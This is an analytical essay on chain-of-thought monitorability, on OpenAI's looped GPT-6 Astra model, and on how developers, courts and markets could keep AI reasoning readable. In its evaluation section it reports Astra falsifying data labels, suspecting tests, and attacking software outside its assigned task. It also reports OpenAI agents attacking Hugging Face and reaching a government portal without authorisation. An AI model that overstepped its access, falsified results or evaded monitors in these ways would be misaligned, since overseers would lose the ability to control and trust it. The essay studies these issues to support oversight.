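OpenAI wrote that results like these made it confident in releasing Astra despite the loss of monitorability. The last row is the least convincing, because OpenAI identified misbehaviour in those tasks by judging the model's chain of thought. A model that writes less about what it is doing could be flagged less often without behaving any better. The rows about refusals, warnings and planted targets are based on what the model did, so they don't have this weakness.

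Astra's reasoning in the simulated coding tasks also showed suspicion of a test more often than Sol's, at 9.6% of the time against 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this correction misses any suspicion that a model did not write down. Apollo Research ran a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Apollo drew only limited conclusions from Astra's low rates, partly because the model so often recognised that it was in a test.

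One outside result contradicts the general picture. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* summarises later UK AISI simulations in which Astra attacked third-party software outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell sharply when the instructions stated that anything not listed was off limits. Astra may well be better behaved than Sol in ordinary office and coding work, but that claim is weaker for difficult security tasks, where a failure would do more damage.

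### Did the architecture cause the decline?

OpenAI denies part of this. It wrote that it was "quite confident" architectural changes did not explain the rise in CoT controllability, and fairly confident that it hadn't directly graded Astra's reasoning to any significant degree. Unlike in earlier models, controllability rose mainly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI gave no data to support its statement about architecture.

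The denial also covers only controllability. It leaves open whether looping helped raise no-CoT capability, which OpenAI found had risen together with controllability. The company's November 2026 study later attributed higher no-CoT capability partly to some architecture changes. According to Understanding AI, the decline probably happened both because smarter models write less anyway and because looping added to the effect.

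Pachocki's ratio doesn't rule out depth as the explanation for the whole jump from Sol to Astra. By a rough calculation, Sol's time horizon would have to double about 3.1 times to reach Astra's. In the research behind the essay on Astra, each doubling took about 1.3 times as many layers, so depth alone could explain the jump if Astra were about 2.3 times as deep as Sol. OpenAI hasn't published either model's depth, but if Sol were somewhat shallower than GPT-4 and Astra somewhat deeper, both could be within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth and still differ by that much. This is only a possibility, because the 1.3 figure is uncertain and comes from adding layers rather than loops.

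Comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, doesn't settle the question. OpenAI trained Sol with the same types of data and methods as Astra, yet Sol followed instructions about its reasoning in only 23.2% of cases. But OpenAI hasn't said whether Sol loops, and the two models also differ in capability. A proper test would require training a looped and an unlooped model that were otherwise alike, which outsiders can't do at Astra's scale. OpenAI has at least looked for the cause of the drop in Astra-class models. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Korbak worked on identifying it.

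### The dispute, claim by claim

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Whether he was right depends on where the line is, and the industry had no agreed text defining it. Hashim describes a strict version, on which no company should take *any* step that trades monitorability for performance, because even a small one breaks the norm. Looping to improve performance would cross that line if it made Astra at all harder to monitor. In a position paper that Pachocki also signed, Korbak and colleagues ask developers only to take monitorability into account when they choose an architecture. A modest increase in depth could meet that standard.

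Several machine-learning writers replied that the alarm rested on a misunderstanding, because reusing layers hides no more reasoning than adding the same number of new ones. The essay on Astra suggests that a looped model is slightly easier to monitor than an equally deep ordinary model, because sharing weights restricts what it can compute. Looping also doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's system card includes samples of Astra's chain of thought, so Kahn's article is wrong about Astra when it says that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language.

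This reply is correct but incomplete, because a depth equal to another model's isn't necessarily safe. The essay quotes a threshold from the researcher Fabien Roger, who would still describe a model as relying mainly on text if it never takes more than 100,000 steps in sequence without passing through readable words. He counts about 400 steps in one pass through GPT-3, which would allow 250 loops. The formula for opaque serial depth counts smaller operations. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and texts of up to 2,048 tokens, it gives about 8,000 steps, so the same threshold would allow only 12 loops. A limit on depth has no definite meaning until people agree on which operations count as steps.

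Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks such limits are much too generous. Specialists in circuit complexity, the theory of what computations of limited depth can achieve, told him that a bound on depth rules out little unless it is very low. He called a bound in the hundreds "a fake bound". The essay's author is less worried about Astra itself, and doubts that a model with twice GPT-4's depth could plan a robust way around its monitors, but thinks a model with 10 or 20 times GPT-4's depth might.

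Greenblatt's follow-up questions are therefore the most important ones in the dispute. After Pachocki replied, Greenblatt pointed out that the reply was consistent with Astra having a configurable "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run the model at much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth in future models. He also asked whether Astra showed an unusual jump in hidden reasoning, and the UK AISI's measurements two days later suggested that it did. OpenAI has not publicly answered the questions about the dial.

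Outsiders can only guess how many loops Astra currently uses. The essay suggests three or four, assuming that a looped model stores somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4 but at least half as many. With half of GPT-4's layers, four loops would give exactly twice its depth. If only part of the network loops, as Kahn reports, the number could be higher. Results from smaller models give some reason to think that adding loops may not be worthwhile. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B found that two passes gave the best trade-off, and that more passes greatly slowed training for hardly any gain. Nobody has published such a test at Astra's scale.

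Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, raised a different worry. He told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Several of the experts Kahn cites shared this fear and were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra's own design. Pachocki evidently took the danger seriously, since he opened his reply by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. A competitor that believed OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning would have more reason to abandon it too, so publishing the depth ratio may have done some good regardless of Astra's real design.

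Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI itself. Other frontier developers don't seem to have responded with depth figures for their flagship models.

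### What held OpenAI back

If the reports are right, OpenAI had a technique that improved its model and deliberately limited its use. If a developer gave up performance to keep reasoning readable, that would be evidence that an incentive influenced the design. But nobody outside the company knows how much performance OpenAI gave up. If Astra would have gained little from more loops, as Nanbeige did, the limit made almost no difference to performance. Pachocki's ratio describes the depth OpenAI chose, which may or may not be lower than the depth at which Astra would have performed best.

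Neither OpenAI's public statements about the limit nor the press coverage of it mentions a law, contract or customer that required it. The commercial pressure Kahn describes works against the limit, because businesses are complaining about the price of frontier models and looping could get more performance from a smaller one. Pachocki gives a scientific reason for the limit: reading the chain of thought helps researchers see how a model's alignment carries over to situations it didn't encounter in training.

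OpenAI also had practical reasons to limit looping. In July 2026 several of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all of Astra's use of software tools, for outside customers as well as its own staff, which it says takes significant computing power. The monitoring covers Astra's chain of thought as well as its actions, so it would have been less useful if Astra had been more opaque. These benefits to OpenAI could explain a modest limit on looping without any outside incentive.

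OpenAI measured a substantial decline in monitorability but released GPT-6 Astra anyway, on the strength of its behavioural results. In the system card, it promised not to accept further degradation "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it didn't say what the limit was. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. As thezvi notes, OpenAI's own summary reports that chain-of-thought monitoring worked less well in some tests than it had for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have judged that this decline was within its limit, or that it had enough other evidence of alignment. Because the limit is unpublished, outsiders can't tell or hold the company to it.

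The press had a clearer effect on disclosure than on design. Pachocki published the depth ratio within hours of The Information's report, to correct it. OpenAI would probably have published the monitorability results anyway, since it had published similar ones for earlier models and could hardly have run so many tests in two days. The system card's account of Astra's training doesn't describe the architecture, and its section on monitorability refers only to "any architectural changes". According to Kahn, Pachocki said that OpenAI would share more details in future. More than a month after the launch, Understanding AI still had only his September ratio to go on. Readers can't convert that ratio into a number of layers or loops, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released that model.

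## Competition between developers, and agreements to limit it

A developer that voluntarily limits looping, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra, may lose ground to a rival that doesn't. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this a coordination problem. Everyone might benefit if all developers kept to readable designs, but each may abandon them for fear of being outcompeted.

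### The race argument, premise by premise

People who expect competition to make AI systems opaque rely on four claims: an opaque design gives its developer an advantage, rivals can copy the design, the harm falls on others as well as the developer, and no developer can keep avoiding such designs while its rivals use them.

Nobody has yet shown that fully latent reasoning has this advantage. Delaney and colleagues say only that a shift away from human language might give comparable performance at lower cost. They also informally asked some technical AI safety people how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The median estimate was a tenfold gain, but the answers varied hugely. A tenfold gain would cut the computing needed for a given result by 90%, far more than looping seems to save.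 The estimate is only a guess, but a developer may start investing as soon as it suspects that a rival will succeed.

Rivals can probably copy the basic idea, because researchers have published several looped and latent designs, though getting one to work in a frontier model would take longer. Developers respond to each other quickly. In Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls competition between them "pretty ferocious" and says new models come out almost every week. Easy copying makes an opaque design less attractive because the lead won't last, but it also lets one developer's switch spread through the industry. This is why some experts saw Astra as a possible first step in a race.

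Outsiders bear some of the harm when an AI system misbehaves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and one gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Other developers may also be harmed, through new regulation. In November 2026 the Australian government released the findings of its review of the Medicare incident and, on the same day, announced plans for binding rules on every frontier company operating in the country, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Neither incident is evidence about opaque designs in particular. The developer whose model causes an accident will probably lose more than its rivals, who may even gain customers, so each developer has some reason of its own to avoid accidents.

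The claim that no developer can resist competitive pressure alone is the weakest of the four, because the usual evidence for it concerns pauses in development. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months, and no lab stopped (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Felstead also quotes Anthropic's warning, from June 2026, that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. But a readable design imposes only the monitorability tax rather than halting all progress, so a company that can't stop for six months may well be able to accept a slightly slower model.

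Developers sometimes hold back on their own. Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer model at the end of September 2026 over safety concerns. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. His argument could extend to design, because a readable model may also benefit its developer. Engineers who can read its reasoning find faulty training tasks sooner, so they might improve it faster than a rival improves an opaque model, and some customers may prefer a system they can check. If these benefits outweigh the disadvantages of making a model readable, competition does not push developers towards opaque models, and they need no agreement to prevent it. Nobody has published figures that would settle this for a frontier model.

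### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose a design once a year. The payoffs below are invented, and they include what each developer gains from debugging and customers but not harm to the public.

| | B is readable | B is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A is readable** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 5, B gets 13 |
| **A is opaque** | A gets 13, B gets 5 | A gets 8, B gets 8 |

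Two developers that build opaque systems earn less than two that build readable ones, because neither has a lead over the other and both have more accidents and take longer to debug their systems.

If they play only once, A does better with the opaque design whatever B does. If B chooses the readable design, A gets 13 instead of 10, and if B chooses the opaque one, A gets 8 instead of 5. B faces the same choice. Both therefore choose the opaque design and get 8 each, though they would have got 10 each if both had chosen the readable one. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

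Playing every year gives them something to lose. Suppose each stays readable until it finds that the other has switched, and then goes opaque for good. Let $\delta$ be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Staying readable is worth $10/(1-\delta)$ in total. Cheating brings 13 in the first year and 8 in every year after that, so staying readable is at least as good when

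$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 13 + \frac{8\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which means $\delta \ge 0.6$.

This assumes that B notices within a year. If A can cheat undetected for $k$ years, it gains 3 in each of those years and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint holds only if $\delta^k \ge 0.6$.

| Time before the rival notices and responds | Lowest weight on next year's payoff at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
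| 6 months | 0.36 |
| 1 year | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 0.77 |
| 3 years | 0.84 |

Staying readable is worth 33.3 to a developer with a weight of 0.7. Cheating is worth 31.7 if the rival notices after one year and 35.2 if the rival notices after two, so the developer would keep an agreement in the first case and break it in the second. Verification therefore matters even between developers who would both prefer a readable industry.

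The weight depends on both the developer's impatience and the chance that the contest will continue. If a developer discounts next year's money by 10% and sees a 30% chance that by then it will have gone bankrupt or someone will have won a decisive lead, its weight is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is barely enough with yearly detection. People who expect the contest to end within a year or two have very little future income to protect, so a belief in imminent superhuman AI makes restraint harder to sustain.

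Outside incentives, such as a customer's price premium or an insurer's discount, could help sustain an agreement even when they are too small to work alone. A developer always gains 3 in the year it goes opaque, so an extra yearly reward of more than 3 for every readable developer would end the dilemma. A reward of 2 wouldn't, but it would raise the payoff from mutual restraint to 12 and lower the required weight from 0.6 to 0.2.

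In some ways, the game makes agreements look more workable than they are. There are more than two frontier developers, and each additional one is another company to monitor. The punishment also defeats the agreement's purpose, because A responds to B's opaque model by building one too. A fine or the loss of a certificate would punish B without making A's systems harder to align, but someone would need the authority to impose it.

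### How developers could check on each other

An outsider can't see a model's architecture by using the model, as the dispute over Astra showed. An open letter on pacing AI development, which Fortune (2026) covered in July, stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. Checking only for opacity would take less work, and Delaney and colleagues outline ways to do it. They want governments to build the verification systems before any agreement depends on them.

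Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal gives a detailed version. Third-party evaluators would confirm the rough spread of opaque serial depth across a company's near-frontier models, meaning all general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier. This would include prototypes that the company uses only internally. A check limited to released products would find a new architecture only after the developer had spent heavily on it, when abandoning it costs more than it would have at the research stage.

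Evaluators might not need to see the architecture. Redwood Research suggests that interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements to the evaluator could be enough. The company could publish the depth of its models as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the same way. That would settle the argument over which operations count as steps and reveal less than a layer count. Evaluators could also compare how much a new method improves a model's scores with and without written reasoning. If the score without written reasoning rises far more than past trends would predict, the method probably allows more hidden thinking.

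Redwood suggests reviewing the evidence on monitorability about every six months. If depth reports followed the same schedule, and rivals could respond as quickly, the required weight in the game would fall to 0.36. That figure assumes the check works, but interviews depend on employees who know the design and will risk their jobs to contradict their employer. Depth reports can also miss private channels between agents, so Redwood wants companies to describe how their agents communicate.

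Developers currently disclose much less than this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which argues for disclosure partly as an aid to coordination, proposes four indicators: how natural a model's reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much reading the reasoning helps them do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covers all four. Even with all four, a rival could see that a developer's monitorability had fallen but not whether architecture was the cause.

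### Matching the agreement to the size of the tax

How much coordination developers need depends on the monitorability tax. Delaney and colleagues compare this tax with how much society benefits from readable models, and they consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements.

A voluntary agreement can work when the tax is small, as in the game, where both developers prefer earning 10 each to 8 each and only need some assurance that the other will comply. If the tax were so large that both would earn 11 with opaque models, neither would want an agreement, however good the verification. A government could still have good reason to require readable reasoning if opacity harmed the public more than it benefited the developers. It might do this by regulating advanced models or refusing to buy opaque ones.

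But a national rule doesn't bind foreign developers. If opaque designs are much cheaper and a country forbids them, research may move abroad or the country's own companies may fall behind. Its government then faces the same choice as developer A. An international agreement would address this, but only if it included the United States and China. The cases with the strongest commercial pressure need this kind of agreement, which is the least likely to exist because it would be the hardest to negotiate and verify.

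By the time the IAPS report came out, one of its authors had become less sure that coordinating to keep reasoning readable was worthwhile. New research from OpenAI and Apollo had shown that some of the reasoning by OpenAI's o3 model was hard to decipher, so readable reasoning might disappear even without a change in architecture. The author also guessed that coordination would probably fail if neuralese were more than about three times as efficient, and the median estimate in the team's survey was that it would be ten times as efficient.

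The author also worried that an agreement could backfire. If it collapsed after a few years, developers would have much more computing power and would apply it to the newly permitted designs all at once, which could cause a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities. But those years would also give researchers more time to study AI systems whose reasoning they could still partly follow, and to use them for safety work. The author remained undecided but leaned towards trying to preserve readable reasoning.

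An agreement is most at risk of backfiring if it bans opaque designs completely and everyone expects it to end. A cap on depth that rose in announced steps would make the shift to such designs more gradual, but some monitorability would be lost. It would also help to know how much developers were preparing for the agreement's end. Redwood asks companies to disclose roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes into designs that allow much more latent reasoning. As a different hedge, Delaney and colleagues propose that outside researchers develop ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case the present one can't be preserved.

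### What developers have agreed so far

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on chain-of-thought monitorability contains the industry norm that comes closest to addressing architecture. It favors designs that need written reasoning, but only until other methods of reading a model's internals give similar insight. It also suggests that a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The brief adds that other considerations may override many of its recommendations. A norm this flexible can influence engineers who already agree with it, but it can't support the kind of restraint in the game because nobody could tell when a developer had broken it.

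Most of the more recent proposals concern the pace of development, and the following statements do not commit anyone to a readable design. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanent access for outside evaluators and coordination both between labs, on common safety standards, and between democratic and authoritarian governments. Fladgate reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed his call to slow down.

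The pledge on evaluators is the closest to being enforceable. Amodei wrote that evaluators embedded in a company should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

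Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, though in September it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report.

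An earlier investigation shows how depending on a company's goodwill can affect outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings, but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in future had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

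This problem is worse for architecture. Outside evaluators who work permanently inside a company are better placed than other outsiders to learn how many times a model loops. But that number is the sort of detail a company would call a trade secret, so the evaluators might know that a design had become far more opaque and be unable to publish it. If the company agreed beforehand, they might be able to publish the model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth without having it redacted. The public pledges don't mention such a figure.

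President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The one-page accord, which Trump has called "morally binding", includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures. Reuters notes that it gives no details on how to carry out the evaluations.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a joint standards body. Hassabis suggested one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-run body that oversees brokers in the United States. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with the other two, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional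 name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, published on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 relays reports that the AI safety body proposed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and specify how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group hadn't decided whether the body should run tests itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be evaluated in the first round, but might be later if their models became capable enough.

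The planned body could influence design through its work on earlier commitments, if a developer had made a definite commitment about monitorability for it to spell out. Its other planned functions concern finished models, accidents and auditors. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, also notes that reports of the plan hadn't set out any enforcement powers. In the game, the body might eventually shorten the time before rivals notice a switch, but so far it has no penalty to impose.

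### Competition law as an obstacle

A serious agreement between developers to limit competition could break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause the same way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

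The legal risk depends on the form of the agreement. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model fails. They describe four versions of this scheme, which carry very different legal risks under Felstead's analysis.

| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
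| They formally agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court could call it an illegal limit on output |
| Each contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | In between, because one developer's failed test still stops another's work |
| A law requires them to pause | Low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Verification makes the legal problem worse. Firm commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties would help an agreement hold by reducing the temptation to cheat, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence that competitors had made an agreement.

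Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general whom federal officials can't restrain. In a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is demonstrably beneficial.

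Developers disagree about how much legal protection they need. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, thought the three companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law leaves room for such talks, citing an earlier statement by the authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity. Lehane is probably right about conversations, but he wasn't addressing a binding promise to restrict what each company builds.

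Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. This concern also applies, to some extent, to standards for architecture. A small company might hope to catch up by using an opaque design that needs less computing, and a standard written by the three leaders would take that option away. The standard would be easier to defend if smaller developers helped write it and if it limited measured opacity, leaving each company free to choose how to stay below the limit.

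An agreement to keep models' reasoning readable would look less like a limit on output than an agreement to pause would, because developers could still release as many models as they liked. A court might therefore be more willing to weigh its benefits, though a plaintiff could argue that the agreement kept cheaper or better products off the market. In a March 2026 article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. He considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The two agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

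The restraint in the repeated game doesn't require a contract, only that each developer can see what the other is doing. Each could set its own maximum depth, publish it and let an outside evaluator confirm that its models stay below it, without promising its rivals anything. According to Felstead's analysis, decisions that companies make independently raise little antitrust concern. OpenAI has published Astra's depth relative to GPT-4, but it hasn't published a maximum or an outside check of the figure.

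## What customers, investors and employees reward

A developer could keep its models readable without an agreement with its rivals if customers, investors or its own staff rewarded it for doing so. Customers already reward reliable behaviour. A business that uses a coding model soon finds out whether the code works, whether the model stays within its task and whether it reports honestly on what it did. But the business can't find out by using the model how many times the model's layers loop, or whether the model's reasoning would reveal a dangerous plan. Two models may behave equally well for months even if only one of them would give a monitor any warning of trouble.

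### Why buyers get less of what they can't see

The economist George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't, so they offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's use of a readable model is worth $15 million to a large customer and costs the developer $13 million to supply, while an opaque model is worth $10 million and costs $9 million. A customer who could tell them apart would buy the readable one, because the customer and developer would have $2 million to share instead of $1 million. But if customers can't tell which is which, and think half the models on offer are readable, they will pay at most $12.5 million, which is less than the readable model costs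 to supply. Once they realise that only opaque models will be sold at that price, they won't pay more than $10 million.

The real market has a few large developers with reputations to protect, so it needn't unravel like this. Reputation only helps, though, if customers eventually learn how good the product they bought is. They notice bad code quickly but may never find out that a model is hard to monitor.

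Publishing test results can help make products safer. The US road-safety agency has crash-tested new cars and published the scores since the 1979 models. In a 1994 study for the agency, Charles Kahane compared the scores with real head-on collisions. When two cars of equal weight collided, a belted driver in the car with good scores was 20 to 25% less likely to die than one in the car with poor scores. Scores improved fastest in the programme's early years, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on collisions fell by 20 to 25% between the 1979 and 1991 models. Cars were also changing for other reasons, so the ratings may explain only part of the fall.

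A monitorability rating would be harder to produce than a car's crash rating and might matter less to buyers. A tester can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's help, but needs the developer's permission to read a model's original reasoning. Car buyers want to survive a crash themselves, whereas much of the benefit of a monitorable model goes to people who didn't buy it, an externality that even a perfect rating would not remove.

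The organisations that might produce such ratings are small. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although donors have promised it about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after an unfavourable report. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluators' work but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An insurer, by contrast, would lose its own money if it rated a model too generously.

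Evaluators may also lack the most relevant information. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" but told its employees not to share model architectures because of the risk of leaks, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. METR could therefore learn a lot about how Anthropic's models behave and still be unable to tell a customer how much hidden reasoning their design permits.

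### Whether customers' demand reaches the developer

Companies that build products on a frontier model have a strong reason to care about its faults, because their own users will blame them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models whether that concern reaches the developer. One provider sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. They act in this order:

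1. The provider decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each company negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each company decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The companies decide how much to produce and compete for consumers.

The companies pay for accidents, through fines and lost reputation, and the provider pays nothing directly. It still gains from a safer model, because access is worth more to a company that expects fewer accidents, and the company will agree to a higher fee. Each company's cost per unit of output is

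$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ is the accident cost that training can remove. The provider trains on $n$ units of safety data and the company adds $k$. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. The exponent $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data help less with a company's particular task.

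Competing companies add more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, but it takes some of those sales from rivals, and the industry as a whole gains nothing from that part. If $m$ companies sell products that are substitutes to a degree $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a company's private gain from lower costs exceeds the industry's gain by a factor of

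$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

With five companies and $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is 2.33. If $\beta$ is 1, each company aims for about 1.5 times as much effective safety data as would be best for the industry as a whole. But if we also count consumers' gains from the products, the best level in this example is slightly above what the companies choose, even before adding the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competitors don't always mean more safety, because each company then sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs.

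The provider may invest too little in safety data because it pays the whole cost but recovers only part of the value through fees. Suppose both sides have equal bargaining power, the provider charges a flat subscription, and $\rho$ is 0.5. As long as the companies also add their own data, the provider buys only a quarter of the amount that would maximise industry profit. If it charges by the token, it buys about 18% in the five-company example. The companies would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates its fee separately, so nobody arranges it. Tsoy finds that, as long as switching is costly, competition between providers lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

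In this model, the companies can make up for the provider's neglect by adding data until they reach their own target. The main result is often wasted money, because each company pays for work the provider could have done once for all of them. But the companies can't fix a model's architecture by adding data. A travel agency, for example, can't make an opaque model readable by training it on more examples of good advice.

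Tsoy studies safety data that never make a model less useful, so the analysis includes no monitorability tax. It also assumes that companies know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate, which removes Akerlof's problem. If they couldn't tell, the provider would have little reason to expect a higher fee for investing more. The analysis also excludes catastrophic risks, which are the strongest reason to want readable reasoning. It therefore gives good reason to expect chatbots that offer less bad advice, but much weaker reason to expect designs that are easier to align.

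In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak rule can make the final product less safe. In their simplest model, a developer builds a general model, a specialist adapts it, and the two share revenue that rises with safety. The table uses the paper's basic figures and an equal split of revenue. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

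| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to safety. When the law requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can add nothing, because it knows the specialist will have to do all the work. A stronger rule for both sides raises safety and both sides' profits. Each side wanted the other to invest more but couldn't rely on a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

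Tsoy doesn't find this backfiring effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simplified costs and failure to model competition and bargaining directly. Specialists also respond differently in Tsoy's model, where they top up the provider's work to their own target even when no law requires it, so a rule below that target changes nothing. Neither model describes the choice of AI architecture well. If a law required companies to monitor the reasoning of the AI systems they use, a company with an opaque system couldn't comply by working harder. It would have to buy a different system, which would put pressure on the developer only if a readable one were available.

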